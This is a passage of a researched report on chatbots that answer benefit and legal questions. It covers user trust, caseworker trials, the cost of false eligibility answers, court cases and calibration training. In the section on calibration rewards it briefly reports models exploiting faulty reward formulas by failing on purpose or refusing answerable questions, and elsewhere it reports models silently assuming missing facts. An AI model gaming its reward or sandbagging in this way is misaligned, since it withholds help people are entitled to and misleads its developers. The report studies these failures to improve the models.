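| First, source named | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.37 |

The effect size is the average gap between the two ratings divided by how much that gap varied from person to person. If the gaps follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.55 means about 71% of people gave the chatbot the higher average rating, and 0.37 means about 64% did. The average gap was no more than half a point on a nine-point scale, so the preference was common but mild.

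People who use a public service assistant know that a chatbot wrote the answer, so the group that knew the source resembles them more closely. That group rated the chatbot's advice about as highly as the lawyers'. The researchers suspect that some people raised their ratings of the lawyers because they felt they ought to trust them. In a third experiment, 110 other people did only slightly better than chance at telling the two kinds of advice apart, scoring 0.59 where guessing gives 0.5.

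Schneiders and colleagues offer several explanations but tested none of them. Lawyers tend to hedge and give both sides of an argument, partly because a client can sue them, while chatbots often sound sure. The lawyers also wrote more, averaging 170 words to the chatbot's 124. But the chatbot's text was harder to read, scoring 72 against the lawyers' 57 on a readability scale where higher means more difficult. People may have favoured the chatbot's answers because they took complexity for quality.

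One of the problems concerned a homeowner whose council had rejected a metal fence. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, except in places such as conservation areas or around listed buildings. ChatGPT-4o advised the homeowner to comply with the council and didn't mention that the fence might not need permission. Nobody systematically checked the accuracy of the advice, so the ratings can't show how often people preferred a less accurate answer.

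The model is now more than two years old, and only three lawyers wrote the other answers. The experiments also compared the chatbot with lawyers rather than with an earlier version of itself, so they can't show whether preference tuning made its advice more persuasive, as it did for the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

### Trust in chatbots on public services and law

Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. They found that 70.8% at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information on public services, and 69.0% did on legal matters. The figures for elections, health and climate change were between 63% and 70%. Most of this trust was moderate, since only 23.5% trusted chatbots "very much" on public services and 18.7% on legal matters.

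These figures are probably too high for the country as a whole. The participants came from an online research panel, and 93% of them had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. Regular users were much more likely than others to trust chatbots on every topic.

People trusted experts, search engines, and friends and family more than chatbots on both subjects. But Enock and Margetts point out that people may choose a source they trust enough over a better one that is harder to reach.

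### Do people check?

Most people say they verify chatbot answers at least sometimes. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users in 2025. Of these, 39 said they never verified answers and 14 said they always did. The most common methods included looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot whose first answer was wrong for half the questions. Participants could consult any source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. Many still accepted wrong answers. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended more on how much they already trusted chatbots than on the answer itself.

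The chatbot's answers included links, but these accounted for only 1% of the pages people visited, excluding other AI tools. This partly reflects the design, because a button below the chatbot made it easy to search Google for the question instead. Visiting more ordinary web pages did not predict better answers. However, the researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict, whereas someone checking a benefit rule can go to an official page.

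Half of the participants used a version of the chatbot that gave the same answers in a warm style, with emojis and an opening "Amazing question!". They agreed with wrong answers more often than participants who used the neutral version. Warmth can therefore make errors more convincing, which is a separate risk from any accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be warm.

In a much smaller study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students used ChatGPT's source links most, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. Someone whose rent depends on the answer might check the sources more carefully than these students, who had no personal stake in questions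 such as why leaves change colour.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) tells new users of GOV.UK Chat to double-check the tool's answers. People in the pilots expected a warning about accuracy and liked the features for checking answers against their sources, but GDS's account of the pilots doesn't include how many people used those features. Some participants said an answer had saved them a call to a department, but a call might have revealed a fact they had not thought to mention.

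There is even less evidence on whether people read past the first line, though some users of Canada's AI Answers apparently didn't scroll far enough to see a clarifying question.

### Labels, hedges and conditions

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 American chatbot users. Each person saw one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some answers carried a confidence label, a percentage, icons for sources, or icons with wording such as a suggestion to double-check. Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

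Right answers received an average rating of 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high, in the same tone and format as the right one. Signs of low confidence also made little difference, lowering the average rating from 3.77 to 3.62. The drop was about the same for right and wrong answers, so hedging helps only if the chatbot hedges the answers that are likely to be wrong.

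People also disagreed about what a confidence figure means. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it meant how much of the answer was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

A condition such as "if your total taxable income is £35,000 or less" avoids this confusion because readers can see which fact to check. It may therefore work better than a general warning, but the experiment tested only expressions of doubt and agreement among sources.

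### Caseworkers with a chatbot's suggestions

Many people who apply for benefits get help from a caseworker at a charity, who might catch an error the applicant would miss. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested this with 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles, who had about four years' experience on average.

The researchers built a set of 770 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California. They began with federal records of mistakes that state agencies had made in real cases, such as miscounting income or misapplying a deduction. GPT-4 drafted questions on these subjects, and specialists who had audited SNAP cases revised them. At least two specialists confirmed each answer.

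Each caseworker answered 45 questions without looking anything up. A control group of 31 had no help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it had written possible suggestions in advance. For each question, the researchers picked the most helpful correct one and, if the models had made any errors, the most plausible wrong one. This let them set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions) to 100%.

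| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49.0% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% |

The best suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points. Even the worst chatbots helped, because the questions were hard and caseworkers got about half of them wrong without suggestions.

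Caseworkers' accuracy gains levelled off once the suggestions were more than about 80% accurate. Those given the most accurate suggestions would have scored at least 96% by following every one, but they rejected many correct ones. On hard questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions averaged just 65%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider caseworkers ignoring correct advice a bigger problem than misleading advice as chatbots improve.

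Caseworkers couldn't tell good suggestions from bad. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (correlation 0.04). They said they followed about 70% of suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot didn't change significantly with its quality. A general warning that made them more sceptical could therefore lead them to reject correct advice as well as errors.

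### Wrong suggestions on easy questions

The damage from a wrong suggestion is clearest in the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw one. The last column of the table is a calculation from the other three. It gives the accuracy a chatbot would need on questions of that kind for caseworkers to do as well with it as without it:

break-even accuracy = (no suggestion − wrong suggestion) / (correct suggestion − wrong suggestion)

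| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

On easy questions, caseworkers' accuracy fell from 75% without help to about 30% with a wrong suggestion, a drop that the researchers round to two-thirds. On hard questions, their accuracy without help was already low, so a wrong suggestion could not reduce it much, while a correct one tripled it.

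A chatbot that is right 75% of the time would therefore help on hard questions and do harm on easy ones. The 81% threshold for easy questions is rough because it is based on only four questions. Chatbots are also probably right more often on questions that people find easy. Still, an agency that knows only its assistant's average accuracy can't tell whether the assistant is making staff less accurate on questions they could already answer.

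### One fact that reverses the answer

SNAP subtracts some expenses from a household's income before applying the net income limit. One question in the trial was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer was yes, because the client was over 60 and received federal disability or retirement benefits. A client aged 22 to 59 who isn't legally disabled can't deduct any medical expenses.

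Each caseworker was given four questions in which a fact about the client could change the answer. Caseworkers did worse on these than on the other questions, with or without suggestions, even though a card on the screen listed the client's age and disability status.

"You can deduct travel to medical appointments" is correct for the first client and wrong for the second. It leaves out the condition that determines who can take the deduction. The trial didn't test incomplete suggestions like this, because the specialists marked every suggestion right or wrong for the client on the card. A caseworker might find an incomplete suggestion harder to reject than a wrong one, since looking up the rule would seem to confirm it.

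Multiple-choice questions also leave little room for conditions. One sample question the researchers gave GPT-4 concerns a full-time student who works 15 hours a week. The most plausible of its four options is that the client doesn't qualify because students must work at least 20 hours. But a student who works 15 hours and cares for a young child could be exempt, and none of the options allows for that.

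### From the trial to everyday use

The trial measured caseworkers' answers, not whether any client applied for SNAP or received it. Members of the public would read the same suggestions with less knowledge of the rules and without a card showing which of their circumstances matter. But they know their own lives and have more reason to be careful, so the results for caseworkers could overstate or understate how often the public would be misled.

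Live answers are also less tidy than selected ones. The suggestions were modelled on a chatbot from Nava, an American company that builds public services and employs one of the researchers. That chatbot got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right, but only 76% of the 89 that the team asked again as open questions. Many of its wrong answers focused on minor points that didn't answer the question.

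*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot of the live version with 61 caseworkers in Los Angeles County. About 65% of them used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, and use declined over time. The 40% improvement in accuracy highlighted in the summary comes from the controlled trial, not the pilot, and is a relative increase, equivalent to an average gain of 21 percentage points.

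Unlike the trial's suggestions, the live chatbot's answers quoted and linked to their sources. Nava reports that some caseworkers held back from using the chatbot because they feared passing on outdated rules, and wanted every answer to show when it was last updated. Others preferred to check each programme's website. Doing so could have caught many of the wrong suggestions in the trial, but the researchers had asked caseworkers not to use outside sources.

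## What a wrong eligibility answer costs a citizen

If an assistant wrongly tells a student that they can't get SNAP, the student can lose up to $306 a month for as long as they believe it. The opposite mistake usually wastes an afternoon, because the state office checks the application and rejects it. A single error rate counts both mistakes equally, so it is a poor guide to harm.

### False "no" and false "yes"

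A false "no" harms people by stopping them from applying. SNAP generally pays from the date of application, so a student who applies a year late doesn't receive benefits for that year. When an agency refuses a claim, it sends a notice and the applicant can appeal. A chatbot's "no" isn't a decision, so the person can't appeal it, and the agency may never find out that they were interested.

A false "yes" mostly wastes the person's time, but it can do much more harm if they act on it, for example by cutting their hours at work, or if the agency also gets the case wrong and pays them. Federal SNAP rules make households repay overpayments even when the state agency caused them. Households lose less than they owe, since they did receive the benefits, but they have probably spent them on food and may have to repay them when they have little to live on.

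An answer that begins with "no" can have the same effect as a false "yes" on eligibility. For example, a person told "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment" keeps money they may have to return.

Simple arithmetic shows how the balance shifts. Let L be the average loss when an eligible person doesn't claim, A the average cost when an ineligible person does, and p the chance that the person asking is eligible. Discouraging the claim costs p × L on average, and encouraging it costs (1 − p) × A. The two are equal at:

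p = A / (A + L)

Above that chance, encouraging the claim does less harm. In the first row of the table, the benefit is worth $1,800 a year, half of all false "no" answers get corrected before the person loses anything, and a wasted application takes three hours worth $20 each. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Loss from a false "no" (L) | Cost of a false "yes" (A) | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
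| Starting case | $900 | $60 | 6% |
| The benefit is worth only $200 | $100 | $60 | 38% |
| 95% of false "no" answers get corrected | $90 | $60 | 40% |
| One false "yes" in ten leads to a debt that does $2,000 of harm | $900 | $260 | 22% |

In the starting case, a person with a one in ten chance of qualifying should still apply. Caution is more reasonable when the benefit is small, a mistake has a good chance of being corrected, or there is a risk of debt. The sums also count every dollar equally, but losing a food budget probably does more harm than the dollar amount reflects, which would lower the break-even chance.

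The calculation assumes that the assistant must steer everyone toward the same decision. An answer that states the condition that decides eligibility lets people work out which group they are in, so it can reduce both losses.

### Errors that official figures miss

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most of the country's benefits, estimates overpayments by checking samples of claims. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), fraud accounted for £6.8 billion of overpayments in 2025–26, claimants' mistakes for £2.0 billion and officials' mistakes for £1.1 billion. Officials' mistakes also left people £1.2 billion short, but that figure excludes anyone who never made a claim, because only claims are sampled.

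The Department for Work and Pensions' *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that existing claimants missed out on £3.7 billion because the department didn't have accurate information about their circumstances. About one in ten claims for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age on low incomes, was affected, and unreported housing costs were one of the two largest causes. The law doesn't entitle these people to the extra money until they report the change, so the department doesn't count it as an underpayment. If an assistant wrongly told a claimant that a rent increase made no difference, the claimant would lose money without appearing in the error statistics.

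The categories could also hide a chatbot's part in an overpayment. Official error covers mistakes by DWP, a local authority or the tax authority, but GOV.UK Chat belongs to the Government Digital Service. If it wrongly told someone not to report a pay rise, the overpayment would probably count as the claimant's error. The head of the National Audit Office already disputes how DWP separates official error from claimant error. DWP blames claimants for some misreported income from other benefits, even though its own records show what those benefits pay. Failures to take account of such income led to £62 million of overpayments in the benefits DWP measured in 2025–26.

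Estimates of take-up, the share of entitled people who receive a benefit, come closer to counting false "no" answers. But DWP's *Income-related benefits* (2025) covers only Pension Credit and Housing Benefit for people of pension age, and the department says it can't currently estimate take-up of Universal Credit. For Pension Credit, a top-up for pensioners on low incomes, Age UK's *1.1 million women pensioners live in poverty* cites official figures of £2.1 billion unclaimed and an average loss of £50 a week, or about £2,600 a year.

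The widest British estimate, in the company Policy in Practice's *Missing Out 2025* (Ghelani, Godoy and Hession, 2025), is that £24.1 billion of support goes unclaimed in 2025–26, spread over more than 7 million households. This includes discounts on broadband and water bills as well as benefits. The company sells tools for finding unclaimed support, so it gains from attention to the problem. For the United States, Chen and colleagues put the figure at over $228 billion a year.

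None of these totals measures how much money people lose because of wrong answers. Ghelani and colleagues attribute the gap to low awareness, complexity and stigma. Wrong answers could worsen the first two, since people who think they don't qualify have no reason to look further.

### Simpler letters and more claims

Experiments on official letters show how strongly wording can affect benefit claims. In the best-known experiment, Bhargava and Manoli (2015, *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*) worked with the US tax authority to write to 35,050 people in California about the earned income tax credit, a payment to low earners. All had filed a tax return and appeared eligible for the credit, but had failed to claim it even after a first reminder. To get the money, they only had to complete, sign and return a short worksheet.

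The researchers randomly varied the letter and the worksheet:

| Mailing | Share who claimed |
|---|---|
| Dense two-page letter and longer worksheet | 14% |
| Simple one-page letter and shorter worksheet | 23% |
| The simple version, with the maximum benefit in the headline | 31% |

The longer worksheet by itself cut claims by 4 percentage points. It added questions about conditions, such as citizenship and investment income, that tax records showed everyone in the experiment already met. In a separate online survey of 2,800 people, those who saw the longer worksheet rated their own chance of being eligible 7 points lower on average. Extra conditions can therefore make people doubt their eligibility even when they meet those conditions.

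A flyer that explained how the credit worked and corrected common myths reduced claims by about 4 points. This complicates the case for having assistants state every condition, because some eligible people might give up after reading the complete SNAP answer, while the short one would have sent them to the state office.

But the simple letter supports the short SNAP answer less than it first appears to. The tax authority had checked its records before writing, so the shorter worksheet could leave out conditions that every recipient met. An assistant given only a student's age and hours can't determine which conditions are safe to omit. The letter also left out eligibility details, but the worksheet included them, so people still saw them before they signed. The authority refused only about 1% of the people it wrote to, whichever version they received, although the rate rose slightly when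 the headline gave an amount.

The headline amount is useful evidence for assistants because it was accurate. The headline described the benefit for people without dependents as "up to $457", and claims still rose by 8 points. An assistant that tells a student SNAP pays up to $306 a month might have much of the same effect as one that promises $306.

### Information and help with SNAP

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, tested whether information was enough to get people to claim SNAP itself, which takes much more work. They studied about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 or over who were probably eligible because they received Medicaid, but who did not receive SNAP. A third were sent nothing. Another third were sent a letter and a reminder postcard saying they probably qualified, with a state phone number for applying. The rest were sent almost the same letter,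 but with the number of a non-profit whose staff would fill in the application with them and help them collect documents.

| Group | Enrolled after nine months | Cost per extra person enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| No letter | 6% | – |
| Information | 11% | About $20 |
| Information and help | 18% | About $60 |

About 30% of people called in both groups that received letters, so the difference between them probably came from the help itself.

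About 75% of applications succeeded in each of the three groups. Encouraging people to apply therefore led to roughly one failed application for every three successful ones, even among people chosen because they were probably eligible. That seems worthwhile, given that benefits for older people average about $1,500 a year.

The letters didn't get the people with the greatest need to enroll. People who enrolled because of a letter had higher incomes and were less ill than those who enrolled without one, and the 70% who never called looked needier than those who did. An assistant that only responds to questions could also miss the people with the greatest need.

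### When messages change nothing

*Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?* (Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues, 2022) reports six later trials in California, with about a million observations in total. Public agencies and a non-profit sent low-income households letters or text messages about the federal and state tax credits. Some messages gave the average credit, some a personal estimate, and some the address of a free tax-help centre. None measurably changed how many households filed a tax return or claimed a credit.

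People did notice the messages, and on average about 10% of the texts led someone to click the link. Linos and colleagues think the task was too hard. In the earlier experiment, people had already filed a return and only had to send back a worksheet, while many of these households would have had to file a tax return for the first time in years.

Given their result, an accurate, encouraging reply about a benefit may change little if people find the application too hard to finish. A false "no" would then also do less harm on average, because many of those who hear it wouldn't have finished a claim. However, someone who asks a chatbot about a benefit has already shown interest, so they may be more likely to act on the answer than someone who receives an unexpected text.

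Evaluations of chatbots have tended not to measure what a wrong answer costs a citizen. The outcomes that Chen and colleagues list for the pilot with Los Angeles caseworkers do not include whether clients claimed or received more. At the launch of GOV.UK Chat, the British government promised that the chatbot would help retired people claim what they are owed, but *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* gives no estimate of extra claims. It does say that government-funded childcare could save parents up to £8,000, so parents wrongly told they are ineligible might lose up to that amount.

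### The cost of a cautious assistant

The letter experiments allow a rough sketch of how many eligible people a more cautious answer might deter. Suppose 100 students who qualify for SNAP and 100 who don't each ask an assistant about it. At the rates from the tax-credit worksheets, 23 of the eligible students apply after a short, encouraging answer and 19 after a complete answer with more conditions. Suppose also that 23 of the ineligible students apply after the short answer but only 3 after the complete one, because most of them can tell from the conditions that they don't qualify.

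The short answer then produces four more good claims and 20 more hopeless ones than the complete answer. With the starting figures from the first table, the extra good claims are worth $3,600 and the extra hopeless ones cost $1,200, so the short answer is better. If a false "yes" instead costs $260 because some people end up in debt, the extra hopeless claims cost $5,200 and the complete answer is better.

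This comparison is biased against the complete answer because it uses the effect of questions that were useless to the people reading them. A condition that might apply also takes extra effort, but it gives readers useful information. The comparison still shows why legal accuracy can't be the only aim. Leaving out a condition matters most when people could face debts or penalties as a result, while including an unnecessary one matters most when the benefit is large and a failed application has few consequences.

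The short answer's advantage also depends on whether it errs toward "yes" or "no". A short answer that errs toward "no" would stop eligible students from applying and save ineligible ones only a few hours.

### Carer's Allowance and a decade of unclear guidance

Carer's Allowance, a British benefit for people who provide at least 35 hours of unpaid care a week, shows how much a false "yes" can cost. Carers may also do paid work, but if they earn even slightly over a weekly limit, they lose the whole allowance for that week.

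Many carers' earnings vary, so it matters whether the department assesses each week separately or averages them. In 2025–26, the weekly earnings limit was £196 and the allowance was £83.30 a week. A carer who earned £150 one week and £240 the next would average £195 and keep the allowance for both weeks. Without averaging, the carer would lose it for the second week. SNAP's student rule raises the same difficulty with hours of work.

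Official guidance on this point was unclear and did not accurately reflect the law between April 2015 and September 2025, according to Public Sector Executive's *New review to support thousands of carers with debts*. Carers kept receiving money that the department later demanded back. Benefits and Work's *Government to review ten years of carer's allowance overpayments* quotes one who had unknowingly built up a debt of £14,000, about 168 weeks of the allowance at the 2025–26 rate. "I was made to feel like a thief," she told the independent review led by Liz Sayce.

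The government published Sayce's *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* in November 2025 and accepted 38 of its 40 recommendations. According to the review's official page, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is reassessing overpayments made between 10 April 2015 and 2 September 2025. DWP promises in *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer's Allowance* to reduce debts or refund money to those affected. Which? reports in *Unpaid carers' benefit debts could be written off* that the government set aside £75 million.

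Refunds won't undo all the harm. BBC News' *Review of unpaid carer debts announced after damning report* notes that *The Guardian* had found hundreds of claimants of the allowance who had been convicted of benefit fraud. It isn't clear how many of these cases involved the faulty guidance.

No chatbot caused these debts, but an assistant that answered faithfully from the guidance would have repeated its mistake.

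Errors from the model itself could be harder to put right than errors in the guidance. The guidance was a fixed text, so the department could use its dates to decide which cases to reopen. A chatbot might give the wrong answer to one carer and the right one to the next, so an agency would need a record of the conversations to find the people it had misled. People sign in to GOV.UK Chat with a government account, which could help the agency trace them if the service keeps their conversations long enough.

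### Who pays when official advice is wrong

In the United States, the person who received the wrong advice usually bears the loss. The leading case is *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond*, a 1990 Supreme Court decision. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder, received a disability pension that would stop if he earned too much. He wanted to take on extra work, so he asked a Navy personnel office about the limit. The staff described a rule that Congress had changed several years earlier and gave him an outdated form. He took the work, went over the new limit and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993.

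The court ruled against him by seven votes to two. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only if Congress has authorized it by law. The pension statute did not authorize this payment, and an official's wrong advice could not change that. The majority also worried that if agencies had to pay for their mistakes, they would protect themselves by giving the public less information.

The argument about information applies with some force to chatbots, since an agency that had to honour every wrong answer might well switch its assistant off. But the rule also leaves people to bear losses that only the agency could have prevented. Richmond had asked before acting, as a careful person should.

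The ruling concerned benefits that the law doesn't allow, so it doesn't stop an eligible person from claiming after being wrongly told they don't qualify. They may, however, have permanently lost the benefits for the earlier months.

British law is also hard on people who are overpaid benefits. Section 71ZB of the Social Security Administration Act 1992 lets DWP recover any Universal Credit paid above a person's entitlement, even if the department alone made the mistake. For Carer's Allowance and other older benefits, the department generally has to show that the claimant misrepresented or failed to disclose a relevant fact. This requirement is a weak protection for people who don't know what they have to disclose, as the carers didn't.

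When the Department for Work and Pensions recovers Universal Credit, deductions generally cannot exceed 15% of the basic monthly allowance, and the department can choose to waive a debt. In *R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023), the High Court found that the department had acted unlawfully by refusing to waive more than £8,000 for a woman after assuring her that her payments were right. She had a legitimate expectation, which under English law can hold a public body to a clear promise.

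A chatbot user would probably find it harder to win on that ground. Courts look for a clear and unqualified assurance about the person's own case. GOV.UK Chat gives general information, doesn't see the person's benefit records, and tells users to double-check its answers. A confident "yes" might look more like a promise than a conditional answer would. But if the user had left out a relevant fact, the department could reply that it had promised nothing about their actual circumstances.

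### A company that had to answer for its chatbot

A Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), had the opposite outcome. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the airline issuing their ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards. The airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to the page that stated this.

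Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected that argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

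That last point conflicts with the usual advice to double-check a government chatbot. But the case is a poor guide to how a benefits claim would end. The airline was paying from its own funds, and no statute forbade it to give the discount. American federal law generally bars people from suing the government for misrepresentation, the ground on which Moffatt won. The tribunal's decision also doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada.

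*Moffatt* documents a real loss from a chatbot's answer, but Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, so the case isn't evidence about preference tuning. The tests of government chatbots in New York, Britain and Canada found wrong answers, but the testers were checking the services and lost no benefits. The costs to claimants described here are inferred from other kinds of bad advice.

Automated decision-making systems have done documented harm. Axios describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to set hours of Medicaid home care. According to Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state over it, thousands of people lost hours, and for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked. When a state wrongly denies people benefits, they can also go months without compensation. A chatbot that only gives information can't directly cut anyone's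 care, but if a state uses one system both to answer questions and to check eligibility, the same mistake could occur in both.

### Who is most exposed

When an assistant leaves out an exception to a rule, people in unusual circumstances are the most exposed. If an answer is right for 95% of those who ask and wrong for the 5% whom an exception covers, the assistant's accuracy looks excellent, even though every wrong answer goes to the same group. People in that group, such as a student with a small child or a carer with irregular shifts, are also less likely to hear the right rule from a friend, because it doesn't apply to most of their friends.

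Reading ability matters too. The chatbot that Chen and colleagues evaluated gave answers at a 10th to 12th grade reading level, above the recommended 8th. The policy manuals are much harder and require college-level reading, so a person who struggles with the answer will struggle even more with the source they are supposed to check it against. Ghelani and colleagues also point to people with poor digital skills, ill health, little time or limited command of the language.

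*Unclaimed support* (2026), a University of Essex working paper on British benefits from 2008 to 2023, finds that eligible households with higher incomes and more education claim less often than disadvantaged ones. The better-off households may need the money less or be entitled to smaller amounts. A false "no" might therefore deter more people who are only just eligible but do the most harm to each person who depends on the benefit. Bhargava and Manoli also found in the tax-credit experiment that, among people with dependents, complex letters did the most harm to the lowest earners.

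An adviser can catch an error before it does harm, for example by asking about a meal plan or noticing that a rule has changed. Even experienced caseworkers followed many of the wrong suggestions in the Los Angeles trial, but in their ordinary work they could ask a colleague or phone the agency. Someone using a chatbot alone at night may have only its answer, and if that answer is "no", they may never ask anyone else.

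## Training and design changes that keep conditions and exceptions in the answer

Developers can change how they train a model, and agencies can change how a service uses it. Developers can already correct a reward model's bias against hedges or train on legal preference data, but nobody has shown that either makes an assistant state more exceptions. Developers can also reward a model for estimating accurately how likely its answers are to be correct.

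### Rewarding honest confidence

A plain right-or-wrong reward gives a lucky guess as much credit as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) instead. The model states its confidence, from 0 to 1, along with its answer, and training scores both:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

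Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |

The model earns the highest average reward by stating 70% confidence. Under the plain reward, it would average 0.70 whatever confidence it stated, so training would not favor stating its confidence accurately.

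The formula also keeps the incentive to choose the answer most likely to be correct. A model that states its true chance of being correct scores the square of that chance on average, which is 0.49 at 70% and 0.81 at 90%.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes to the formula can destroy that incentive. If a developer doubled the squared penalty, an honest attempt at a question with a 30% chance of success would earn −0.12 on average. A wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better by failing on purpose. If training counted a refusal as wrong, the model could learn to refuse questions it might have answered. The researchers found that models exploited faulty formulas on some questions, while sound formulas were resistant to this.

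Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, which left the model without facts it needed, much as a failed search would.

| | Plain reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same kind of question | 0.37 | 0.03 |
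| Accuracy, six other sets of questions | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar ones, the model's confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points, so an agency couldn't assume that training on trivia would calibrate answers about benefits. The model's answers also averaged 249 word fragments, compared with 92, because it reasoned about its uncertainty. Skipping that reasoning cut the average to 113 and still held the calibration error on familiar questions to 9 percentage points.

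The experiment started from a model that had not been preference-tuned, so it doesn't show that RLCR would undo overconfidence caused by preference tuning.

### What a confidence score leaves out

RLCR would not teach a model to include an exception if graders ignored its omission. If they accepted "Yes" as the right answer for the café worker who asked about SNAP, the training would reward confidence in that answer. Graders would have to fail any answer that omits a provision that could change the result, and lawyers would have to list those provisions for thousands of training questions.

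Even then, "I'm 70% sure you qualify" wouldn't tell a student to check their meal plan. The score may be more useful to the agency, whose software could pass answers scoring below a cut-off to staff. The agency would first need to test that cut-off on its own questions. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence can vary even between answers that mean the same thing.

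### Asking for the deciding fact

An assistant can ask the user for a missing fact, as GOV.UK Chat already does when a query is ambiguous, but this helps only if the assistant asks the right question.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, first tested how well people describe a legal problem by having 16 students read about a real Chinese civil case for two minutes and then write to a legal assistant from memory. Law students included 86.6% of the details that mattered to the dispute, and the other students 68.1%, in messages of similar length. When the researchers gave three advanced models accounts with essential facts missing, the models pointed out the gap only 4% to 7% of the time and simply predicted the verdict 34% to 41% of the time.

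The researchers then built complete and incomplete accounts of 432 cases and compared models' predictions with the courts' decisions. The scores below measure agreement with the courts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | No question asked | Questions that recovered the missing facts | Questions that didn't | Complete account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
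| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

For all three models, asking the wrong questions was worse than asking none. Even when it was told to ask something and had two attempts, Claude Opus 5 failed to ask a single useful question in 26% of cases. Models did worst when the dispute was about an amount of money.

An eligibility rule should be easier than a court case because the rule lists the facts that matter, while a court weighs evidence. But the people in these tests were simulated and cooperative. Real users may not answer a model's questions, as some users of Canada's AI Answers didn't. The prompt also made models ask too often when they already had enough information.

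An agency could grade its assistant's questions the way *PLawBench* (2026) does. The benchmark gives credit for asking about a specific fact that could decide the case, and deducts points when general questions about safety or feelings take the place of such questions. An assistant would earn credit for asking "Does a meal plan cover most of your meals?" but not for asking "Can you tell me more about your situation?"

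Preference tuning may discourage models from asking about missing facts, but it is probably not the only cause. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a study in which models silently assumed the missing facts 41.1% of the time. It also cites evidence that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average. Such training usually rewards correct answers and doesn't use human preferences.

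### Putting the condition first

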